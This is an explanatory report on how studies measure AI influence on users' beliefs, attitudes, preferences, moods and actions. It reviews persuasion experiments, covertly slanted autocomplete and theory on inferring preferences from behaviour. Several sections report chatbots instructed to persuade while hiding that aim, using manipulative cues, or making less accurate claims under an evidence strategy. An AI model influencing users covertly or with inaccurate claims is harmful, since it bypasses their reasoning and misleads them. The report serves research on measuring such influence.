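# Measuring belief, preference and mood versus behaviour in studies of AI influence

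## What an influence study can measure

Researchers who study AI influence ask whether an AI system changes what its users believe, prefer, feel or do. The systems include chatbots, writing assistants that suggest the next words of a sentence, and recommenders, which choose the posts, songs or products a person sees. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats such systems as large-scale behavioural interventions because people now use them as tutors, advisers and companions. To test that view, researchers have to decide what to record.

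Suppose a woman talks for seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to get her to sign a petition. The petition asks that seats in parliament match how people vote. A researcher could ask her before and after the conversation how strongly she supports the petition, ask about her mood, record her pulse with a wrist sensor, or see whether she signs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with British adults, in which the researchers recorded support ratings and real signatures but not pulse.

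These records can conflict. She might sign out of politeness without changing her opinion, or come to support the cause but still refuse to give her email address. Her heart might race because the chatbot annoys her.

### The states and the actions

A *belief* is a person's judgement of how likely or true a claim is, for instance that a different voting system would produce more coalition governments. In *Attitudes*, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021) note that outside evidence can confirm or refute at least some beliefs, which is much harder with likes and dislikes. A chatbot can change a belief without reversing it. If someone rates a claim at 60 out of 100 before a conversation and 90 afterwards, their belief has become much stronger, but a yes-or-no question would not detect the change. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) therefore measures the side a person takes and the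 strength of the belief separately.

An *attitude* is a person's general evaluation of something, such as a policy, a person, a brand or a painting, as favourable or unfavourable (Tormala and Rucker, 2025, *Attitudes*). It differs from a passing feeling. Albarracin and colleagues give the example of a dieter who enjoys the smell of a bakery but remains wary of the cookies. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant configured to argue one side. The assistant affected the writers' behaviour, measured by independent judges' ratings of the opinions in the posts. It also shifted the writers' answers in a later survey, which are evidence of their attitudes.

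A *preference* is a ranking of options. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish it from desire, which has a single object. A listener can like both jazz and folk and still prefer jazz. Her ranking is a stated preference if she gives it herself and a revealed preference if a music recommender infers it from what she plays. After months of folk recommendations, she may play more folk because she now prefers it or only because it appears at the top of the screen, and the play count would be the same in both cases. Franklin and colleagues favour a much wider definition of preference, covering any mental process that brings about liking or disliking. That would include attitudes and some emotional reactions, so the narrower definition is more useful for deciding what a study has measured.

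*Mood* is a diffuse emotional state that lasts hours or days. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, separates it from emotion, which is shorter and has an identifiable trigger, whereas a mood often has no clear source. Asking the woman how she feels straight after a seven-minute chat therefore mostly captures an emotion. To learn whether a companion chatbot lowers its users' mood, a researcher has to ask repeatedly over days or weeks. The wording of a question is not enough to show which of the two it measures, because common questionnaires use words such as "tense" and "nervous" for both.

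A *behavioural outcome* is an action that somebody observes, such as a signature, a donation or a click, rather than a stated intention. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether they wished to sign, but counted as signatories only those who then went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and pressed a button. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also measures a behavioural outcome, the amount of real money given to charity.

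### From the AI's output to the researcher's record

Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and moods are all *latent states*, conditions of a person that others can only infer. The inference runs backwards along a chain:

AI output → latent state → report, action or body signal

A study participant reads or skims text from a chatbot. The text may change something in her, and that change may show up in an answer, an action or a bodily reaction. A transcript records the text, and a questionnaire, a signature and a pulse sensor each record a different result, but no instrument measures the change itself.

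A self-report depends on more than the state itself, because the person must notice the state, fit it to the researcher's scale and be willing to disclose it. For attitudes, Albarracin and colleagues also distinguish an evaluation stored in memory from a judgement that someone forms on the spot using whatever information is most salient. Just after a persuasive conversation, the chatbot's arguments are salient, so researchers cannot tell from a single rating of 6 out of 7 whether the change will last or be gone by the evening.

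Actions depend on cost, opportunity and habit as well as on what a person thinks. A racing pulse fits fear, anger and delight about equally well, and *How to improve eyewitness testimony research* warns that one physiological index is not enough to identify the emotion. *Multimodal prediction of trait emotional intelligence* cites several studies in which self-reports and physiological measures of emotion did not correlate, and lists socially desirable answering and poor emotional self-awareness among the possible reasons. However, a woman who says she feels calm while her pulse climbs may still be reporting her feelings accurately.

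Researchers can miss influence if they measure it at only one point. A more recent paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, covers two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty, some of them with slanted autocomplete suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. A log of accepted suggestions, the obvious record for a company to keep, would have shown no influence on that group.

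Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as causes of each other, so signing a petition could make a person support it more. The order of measurement therefore matters. Hackenburg and colleagues took their second support rating after the conversation but before the signing step, so signing could not affect the rating.

### Reading an experiment

*Random assignment* means that chance decides which participants are exposed to the AI influence. If a computer flips a coin for each of 1,000 volunteers, about 500 land in each group, and any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

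The *control group* gets something else for comparison, and that choice changes what the result means. In the petition experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling, so the result estimates what a persuasive conversation adds to a neutral one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gave its control group static cards with one-sided arguments. Its result estimates what an AI conversation adds to slanted reading matter, which is a harder test.

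The *treatment effect* is the average difference between the groups afterwards. If 30 per cent of the control group and 45 per cent of the treatment group sign, the effect is 15 *percentage points*. The same result can be reported as a 50 per cent increase in signatures, which sounds much larger. Ratings have no such natural unit, so researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of 0.3 points is a *standardised effect* of 0.2.

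Readers easily confuse percentage points with standardised units. In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 19.7 percentage points on signing a petition and 0.15 standardised units on support for it. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which never exceeds 0.5, so 19.7 points amount to at least 0.39 standard deviations. That is more than twice the effect on support, but it doesn't show that the conversations changed behaviour more than twice as much as they changed minds, because signing is a yes-or-no choice and someone who already likes a cause may need very little prompting to sign.

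*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. At a reliability of 0.64, 36 per cent of the variation is random error. This error leaves the raw difference between groups unchanged on average but widens the spread of answers. It therefore multiplies a standardised effect, which is the difference divided by that spread, by the square root of the reliability. In this example, a true effect of 0.25 is measured as 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

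*Validity* is whether a measure captures the state it is meant to. A pulse sensor can be reliable and still be useless for measuring support for electoral reform. Milder failures are harder to notice. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* compared students' averaged ratings of momentary feelings with their general descriptions of themselves. The correlations ran from 0.39 for shame to 0.61 for boredom, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so the two measures shared only about 15 to 37 per cent of their variation. A chatbot study could still report either measure as "shame".

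### Change, cause and legitimacy

Studies often run together three questions: whether a person changed, whether the AI caused the change, and whether the influence was legitimate.

People's judgements can change without any influence from AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. Before they saw any AI answers, their judgements leaned slightly one way in the first block of trials (52.2 per cent) but lost that lean in later blocks (49.2 per cent). A researcher who compared only the start and end of the study could have attributed that change to whatever happened in between. When participants then saw an AI's answers, they changed their own on 32.7 per cent of trials where the AI disagreed and on 0.3 per cent where it agreed, a difference too large for practice to explain.

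A control group also helps show how much of a change in support for the petition was caused by the chatbot. If average support rises from 4.0 to 4.6 among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot, and from 4.0 to 4.2 in the control group, the persuasive conversation caused 0.4 of the 0.6-point rise. This 0.4 is an average effect. If a conversation raised support by one point in half the participants and lowered it by one point in the other half, the average effect would be zero even though everyone had changed. An experiment also can't observe what a participant who had the conversation would have thought without it.

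When people use a system for years, even the right comparison is uncertain. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a person's initial state is a poor baseline for harm, because many changes are natural or welcome. For example, a news recommender that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs. They discuss attempts to estimate "natural shifts" instead, which are the changes people would have undergone with no recommender.

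Judging whether influence was legitimate requires evidence beyond the treatment effect. One chatbot might raise support by 0.4 with accurate figures and another by inventing a deadline, and their measured effects would be identical. The models in the petition experiments were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade (participants learned the truth afterwards), but the signature count doesn't reflect that. Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation in terms of the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and the harm it does. Lawmakers and philosophers differ on which influence is legitimate. This report covers whether people changed and whether the AI caused the change.

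### Why counting manipulative messages is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues separate *process*, how an AI tries to influence someone, from *outcome*, what happens to that person. They measure process by counting the model's responses that contain manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. This count is useful because developers can make it before release and because, in Akbulut and colleagues' view, trying to bypass someone's reasoning is wrong even when it fails.

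Counting manipulative cues in a transcript doesn't show their effect on readers, because an appeal to guilt may persuade one reader and irritate another. In the DeepMind study's public policy experiments, explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of responses with such cues from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent but made no significant difference to participants' beliefs or actions. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of conversational avatars and environmental attitudes, uses research on persuasion strategies to describe the avatar's language and treats the effect on people as a separate empirical question.

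The opposite error is also possible, because people can be influenced without noticing an attempt to influence them. About three-quarters of the people who received the slanted autocomplete suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

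## Why actions alone do not reveal a changed mind

A record of people's actions doesn't show whether their beliefs, their values or the ease of acting changed. A researcher who distrusts questionnaires might still record only actions, since anyone can check a signature or a donation.

### A simple rule for acting

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a public meeting about saving her local bus route. Let *p* be her belief that the meeting will save the route if she goes, *u* the value she puts on keeping it, and *c* the cost of an evening out, in the same units as *u*. She goes if

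p × u > c

Suppose u is 10 and c is 4. At first she thinks the meeting is almost pointless, with p at 0.10. A chatbot then tells her about similar campaigns that worked, and p rises to 0.35. The left side of the rule goes from 1.0 to 3.5, which is still less than 4, so she stays at home. The attendance sheet would not show that p has more than tripled. Experiments that record both opinions and actions, covered later, include real cases like this.

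If p stays at 0.35 but the cost falls to 3, perhaps because a chatbot finds her a lift, she goes, since 3.5 is more than 3. The AI has caused an action without changing her mind about anything. Random assignment would show that the AI raised attendance, but not whether it did so through belief, value or cost.

The threshold also distorts the size of an effect. At a cost of 4, this woman needs a belief above 0.40 to act. A rise of 0.10 brings everyone in a group to the meeting if they all start at 0.35, but nobody if they all start at 0.10. This may be why Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger effect on signing than on support.

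A third case is harder to fix. Suppose one person has p = 0.5 and u = 8, and another has p = 0.4 and u = 10. Both products are 4, so both people go to any meeting whose drawbacks total less than 4 and skip any whose drawbacks total more. A researcher could vary the drawbacks over a thousand meetings and learn the product very precisely, but could not learn p and u separately. If a chatbot made someone more hopeful about the route but made her care about it less, the two changes could cancel exactly.

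### Why bets do not isolate a belief

Economists have long tried to infer people's beliefs by offering them bets. Someone who will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains seems to think the chance of rain is 40 per cent. Tsakas (2023) explains in *Belief identification by proxy* why this works only if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it rains.

His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. If she values money equally in both cases, her indifference means she puts the chance of recovery at 90 per cent. However, she may value money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together.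 If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference means she puts the chance at 75 per cent.

The same thing can happen with any set of bets. A person's expected utility adds up, over all the possible outcomes s, her belief μ(s) multiplied by the utility u(s) of what she gets in that outcome. An observer can replace her beliefs with any others, μ′(s), as long as none is zero, and adjust the utilities to compensate:

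u′(s) = u(s) × μ(s) / μ′(s)

Each product of probability and value stays the same, so her choices between bets do too. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) adds that the problem remains even when all her choices fit a model in which money is worth the same to her whatever happens, because that model could still be false.

This matters for studies of political persuasion because, as Tsakas notes, psychological theories of polarisation such as motivated reasoning typically imply that people's utilities depend on which outcome is true. A partisan who bets on her own party may be expressing loyalty as well as a forecast. Leonard Savage, a founder of subjective probability theory, knew of this difficulty and wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

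### Repeated choices

A recommender can record thousands of choices by the same person, but even that much data may not show why the person made them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that work with such sequences of choices. Dynamic discrete choice is a branch of economics, and inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its actions. Both face an *identification problem*, which means that even unlimited data would fit more than one explanation.

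Researchers in both fields describe a person by her rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor β, which sets how much later rewards count. Together these give each action a total value, Q:

Q = reward now + β × expected value of what follows

They also assume some randomness, so that people choose the higher-valued action more often but not always. In the standard model, if the scale of the randomness is 1, the probabilities of choosing actions a and b are related by

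log(probability of a / probability of b) = Q(a) − Q(b)

Suppose a listener plays folk 73 per cent of the time and jazz 27 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so folk is worth about 1 more to her than jazz. The data determine only this difference, so the two values could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100.

The difference has several possible sources. She may enjoy folk more, by 1 unit. Or she may enjoy both equally but believe that playing folk has a 50 per cent chance of improving her later recommendations, which would be worth 2 units to her. If β is close to 1, this belief also produces a difference of about 1. If an AI system changed her from one kind of listener into the other, her play counts would stay the same.

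*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) tries to infer people's beliefs from their choices between two answers, and it describes another ambiguity. The reward for a correct answer and the randomness of people's choices enter its model only as a ratio, so two people with the same beliefs would produce the same data if one cared twice as much about the reward and chose twice as erratically.

The data provide too few numbers to determine the model's unknowns. For an app with three screens and two possible actions on each, the data provide three numbers, the probability of the first action on each screen. The model has nineteen unknowns: six rewards, twelve independent probabilities for which screen comes next, and a discount factor.

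### Two readers with the same habits

*Reward shaping* is a way to build different rewards that lead to identical choices. Pick any number h for each situation a person can be in. Then change the reward for each action to

new reward = old reward + β × (expected h of the next situation) − h of the current situation

The person gains h when she arrives in a situation and loses it when she leaves, so h does not change how her options compare.

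Suppose two users have an app that offers news articles and funny clips, with no discounting (β = 1). The first user enjoys reading the news, which gives her a reward of 2. The second dislikes reading it, which gives him a reward of −3, but he gets 5 from closing the app well informed. Both get 1 from watching clips. Their rewards differ by reward shaping, with h set to −5 for being informed and 0 for everything else.

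| | Total from news | Total from clips | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys reading, original app | 2 | 1 | News |
| Wants to be informed, original app | −3 + 5 = 2 | 1 | News |
| Enjoys reading, updated app | 2 | 1 | News |
| Wants to be informed, updated app | −3 + 5 = 2 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Clips |

In the original app, the two users behave identically. Then the company updates the app so that each clip ends with a short news summary. The first user keeps reading articles, while the second switches to clips because she can now get the information without reading. If a chatbot had turned the first kind of user into the second a month before the update, the log would have shown no change until the update. An analyst would then probably attribute the sudden switch to the update.

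In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards can't be told apart using each kind of data, even with an infinite amount of it. They also point out that this ambiguity is often harmless. A company that only wants to predict clicks in the original app can use either account of the reader, because both give the same predictions. The ambiguity matters more in an influence study, because the researcher wants to know which account is true and whether it has changed.

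In the example, the rewards change but the users' beliefs about the app stay the same. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies an observer who is unsure what an agent believes about how the world works. Past behaviour narrows those beliefs down only partly, so the observer can predict only a range of possible actions in an unfamiliar situation.

### Preferences and planning

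The people in the examples so far pursue their goals competently, apart from random noise. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who misjudges those mistakes will infer the wrong preferences.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits later has a reward of 30. The person discounts *hyperbolically*, a pattern that fits human behaviour better than the constant rate most models assume. A reward one step away counts for half its value, and a reward two steps away counts for a third. Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she goes ahead. After she buys it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

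What she does next depends on how she plans. If she sticks to her original plan, she buys the membership and exercises. If she doesn't foresee her change of heart, she buys it and goes home. If she does foresee it, she never buys it. Her rewards are the same in all three cases. Suppose that in the second case she talked to an AI fitness coach between buying the membership and going home. A researcher who assumed consistent planning could conclude that the coach had put her off exercise.

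According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), an observer with the wrong model of how people decide still infers a well-defined reward, but it may differ from the person's own.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan but knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors.

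Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Since this planner works with every reward function, the behaviour alone cannot rule any of them out.

Some of the resulting explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. A third reverses any sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is very bad at getting it.

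Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data, makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A planner and reward function that explain the behaviour must together generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The reflex explanation is close to that minimum because it is a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. A sensible explanation is much longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed explanation either, which adds only two minus signs to the sensible one.

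The absurd explanations are provably simple, given a reasonable choice of programming language. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that every sensible explanation is more complex. They support this by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even within one person over time. The reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an observer can't identify what someone wants by choosing the simplest explanation.

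Nobody believes that their friends want nothing, or want the opposite of what they pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people rule out these explanations using shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act. They call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone can't supply them. In their poker example, opposite goals and beliefs lead to the same action. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better.

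Advertising raises the same problem for studies of influence. Suppose people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert. The advert may have made them want the product, or it may have led them to act against unchanged wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations fit the purchases, so we can't tell from sales figures which is correct.

### What narrows the possibilities

These results apply to actions alone, but researchers can add other information. The simplest addition is a known reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning a game. This was possible because a server's goal is hardly in doubt and because the researchers restricted the form the beliefs could take. *Who is More Bayesian* likewise treats the reward for a correct answer as known. Its proof that choices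 can then reveal beliefs also requires the experiment to include some starting probabilities very close to 0 and others very close to 1.

A researcher could apply this to the bus route by offering a ticket that pays 10 if the meeting succeeds. The person with p = 0.5 would pay up to 5 for it and the person with p = 0.4 up to 4, so the ticket would reveal a difference in belief that attendance could not. As with the insurance, this works only if money is worth the same to them whether or not the route survives.

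Asking people what they believe is more direct. If someone stops going to meetings once the cost passes 4 and reports a belief of 0.5, the researcher can infer that she values the route at 8. But this inference depends on an accurate report. If her real belief is 0.4, her real value is 10, and the researcher has both numbers wrong but still predicts her attendance perfectly.

Another approach is to find something that changes one component and leaves the others alone. Tsakas imagines the paralysed man joining a drug trial, with an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he got. The value of money to her therefore can't distort her bets on which one it was, as long as each bet pays out only if he recovers or only if he doesn't. Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug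 at 75 per cent if he recovers and 25 per cent if he doesn't. The only beliefs that fit both figures are that he has a 25 per cent chance of recovery without the drug and a 75 per cent chance with it. The method still assumes that she doesn't care about the drug for its own sake, but this is much easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

Economists often fix the value of one action in each situation instead. For example, they may assume that a reader who gives up on an online serial gets a reward of zero from then on. If the discount factor and the person's beliefs are also known, the choice probabilities then determine all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong value for the fixed action gives wrong rewards even though the model fits the data perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that the assumed value is right.

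Observing people in several settings also helps, as the app update did with the two readers. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to recover rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But the proof requires the person to have the same rewards in both environments and to decide in the way the model assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for handling uncertain or error-prone people assume that the way those people choose stays fixed over time. A study of AI influence can't assume this, because its purpose is to detect change. If a researcher observes someone in one setting before they use a chatbot and in another afterwards, the researcher can't tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from the setting or from a change in the person. A better design is to randomly assign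 people to use the chatbot or not, observe both groups in both settings, and compare the groups.

Observing people in more settings helps only if the observer also assumes something about how people plan, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who knows how people would behave in every situation. In practice, researchers can make modest assumptions, such as that people usually prefer more money to less, and check whether their conclusions still hold when they vary those assumptions.

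### The revealed-preference reply

Some economists would call this search misguided. On the *revealed-preference* view, a preference is only a pattern of choice. If two reward functions predict the same choices in every situation, they describe the same preference, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit can describe the same temperature, and there is no further fact for the researcher to find.

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the general form of this view behaviourism and argue against it. They defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are real things that scientists infer from their effects, as they do electrons. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends the behavioural view of preference but grants that it needs some facts about the mind, because the theorist has to describe the options a person is choosing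 between. If a woman clicks "sign" thinking that she is joining a mailing list, her click doesn't show that she prefers signing a petition to not signing it.

The reply is right about some cases, such as adding 100 to every reward. That changes nothing anyone should care about, so an influence study doesn't need to detect it. The woman deciding about the bus meeting is a better test. Her belief rose from 0.10 to 0.35, but at a cost of 4 she stayed at home both before and after the conversation. If her preferences consist only of the choices she actually made, they didn't change. Yet at a cost of 3 she would have stayed at home before the conversation and gone to the meeting after it.

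A defender of revealed preference can answer that the pattern includes choices that nobody has offered her yet. This is sensible, and it brings the view much closer to that of the philosopher Francesco Guala, who treats preferences as dispositions to choose that depend on a person's beliefs and can have many causes. But it gives up the practical advantage that made actions attractive, because a log doesn't show unoffered choices any more than it shows beliefs. The two news readers had different dispositions from the start, but the company could not see this until it changed the app.

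Mentalists and strict behaviourists still disagree about cases where no possible choice would reveal a difference, as with the wife's insurance if bets are the only choices that count. A mentalist holds that she really believes either 90 or 75 per cent, while a strict behaviourist denies that there is anything to know beyond her possible choices. Researchers studying AI influence can leave that dispute open, since on either view a person can change while her recorded actions stay the same. They can detect some of these changes by offering choices that ordinary use of the system never presents, such as the same meeting at several different costs.

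## Surveys of opinion before and after contact with an AI

A record of people's actions can be explained in many ways, so most studies of AI persuasion use surveys to measure what people think. Participants usually answer once before contact with the AI and once after.

### The standard design

A participant reads a statement such as "Britain should change its voting system" and rates her agreement on a slider from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her to talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to do something else as part of a control group. Afterwards, she rates the statement again. The researchers subtract the control group's average second rating from the treatment group's. Some weeks later, they invite both groups back to rate the statement once more, to see how much of the difference remains.

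With random assignment, the ratings given after the conversation are enough to estimate its effect, so researchers collect the earlier rating mainly to make the estimate more precise. Much of the variation in later ratings comes from disagreements that existed before anyone used the chatbot, and researchers can use the earlier ratings to remove that part. If the two ratings correlate at 0.75, the earlier one accounts for 0.75², or about 56 per cent, of the variance in the later one. A study of 1,000 people is then roughly as precise as a study of 2,300 people that skipped the earlier rating.

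The earlier rating also shows who opposed the statement at the start, and it lets researchers calculate a *change score* for each participant, the second rating minus the first. One person's change score is much less trustworthy than the group average, so these scores are not a reliable list of the people the chatbot persuaded.

Follow-up surveys can also mislead because some participants don't return. If people who were annoyed by the chatbot ignore the later invitation, those who return will be the ones it persuaded most easily, and the effect will seem to last longer than it did. Researchers can check for this by comparing how many people dropped out of each group and how those people had rated the statement at the start.

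### Experiments on policies and candidates

The largest study of this kind covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed each model to argue for a set position using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or giving evidence. Participants had to complete only two turns to be paid, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

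These conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would raise agreement by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more persuasive.

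Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o raised it by 2.9 points more than that. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies. Their studies were smaller and could have missed a three-point gain, although the country and the issues also differed.

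Giving facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. But models using the evidence strategy were often less accurate. In fact-checks of one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were rated accurate under that strategy and 78 per cent under the others. Researchers can't tell from a slider rating whether someone has learned something true or now believes a mistake.

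After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. At that rate, a 9-point rise would shrink to between 3 and 4 points. So most of the change measured straight after a conversation is temporary, but a substantial part lasts at least a month.

The participants were online survey workers, not a representative sample, but weighting the results to match the UK population by age, sex and education made almost no difference. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, says in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear whether people outside a paid survey would spend nine minutes in political argument with a chatbot.

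Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked people about real candidates. Their participants included more than 5,800 people during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and another 500 asked about a local US ballot measure, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. According to an AFP report in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 presidential election, and moved people in Canada and Poland who supported the other side by up to 10 points.

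The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. About one in 25 Americans changed their answer, as did roughly one in 10 Canadians and Poles. These proportions measure something different from the rating effects, though the numbers are similar, because an average shift of four points could lead far more or far fewer people to change their answer. Some people change their answer without any persuasion, so only switching beyond the control group's level counts as an effect of the chatbot. Even then, "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", as the senior author David Rand told AFP.

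About a third of the American effect remained after a month, close to the 36 to 42 per cent that the published study reported for Britain. Rand told AFP that the British figure was around half. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in a real campaign. This knowledge could have reduced the measured effect by putting participants on their guard, or increased it by revealing which answer the researchers were looking for.

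### Switches, shifts and repeated conversations

A five-point rise in average support could mean that some opponents became supporters, or that people who already agreed became more certain. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* calls a change of side a *belief switch* and the distance a rating moves towards or away from the AI's position a *belief shift*. Someone who goes from 45 to 55 after reading an AI response in favour of a statement has switched, with a shift of 10. The rise from 60 to 90 described earlier is a shift of 30 without a switch.

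In the experiment reported in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions, read an AI response to each and rated them again. The responses varied in how detailed they were and how confident they sounded. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes overall. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs, but they made fewer people change sides. A company that counted only changes of side would therefore underestimate the effect of a very confident chatbot.

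The study also sorts responses into five categories. People can *flip* to the AI's side, *reinforce* a view it shares, *weaken* a view it opposes, stay *unchanged*, or *deviate*, which means moving away from the AI's position. Deviation was surprisingly common. Participants had to say which side they thought the AI had taken, and their answers showed that many deviations came from misreading its response. Others may have been random, because people rarely give the same number twice. Every trial included an AI response, so the experiment couldn't measure how much ratings change when people read nothing between them.

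The design of the slider affects the count of switches. People could not set it to 50, because the researchers wanted them to take a stance. A person with no opinion had to choose a number like 49 or 51, and a two-point move from one to the other would count as a switch.

Most persuasion experiments involve a single conversation, but the Talk2AI project followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations in spring 2025. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, and *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analyses it. Participants kept the same model and the same topic throughout, either climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. They first wrote at least 50 words about their own position, then talked with the model for ten rounds. Afterwards they rated how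 strong their initial arguments were, which the researchers used to track conviction, and how much the conversation had changed their views.

People who began with high conviction mostly kept it for all four weeks. Their ratings of how much the AI had changed their views varied more, with many between 60 and 90 on the 100-point scale. These results can be consistent. A participant could learn from a chatbot that her favourite climate policy has a serious drawback, count that as a change in her views, and still think her original arguments are strong. But she could also give a high rating out of politeness.

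The design can't separate these explanations. All participants talked to an AI, so there is no control group to show how conviction changes without one. They also first rated their conviction after their first conversation, so the study would have missed any immediate drop. In the early rounds, the website offered them ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have made them more resistant than ordinary users. Carrillo and colleagues provide good evidence that conviction was stable from week to week, but much weaker evidence about whether the AI had already changed it.

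### Influence through autocomplete

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two autocomplete experiments that tested a less obvious kind of influence than a political discussion with a chatbot. In such a discussion, people can at least see that the chatbot is making an argument.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had configured to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, with no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that placed the question about testing among unrelated questions.

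Autocomplete produced a shift of almost half a point, and reading the list produced a smaller one. Writing alongside the suggestions must therefore have added to the effect of the arguments themselves.

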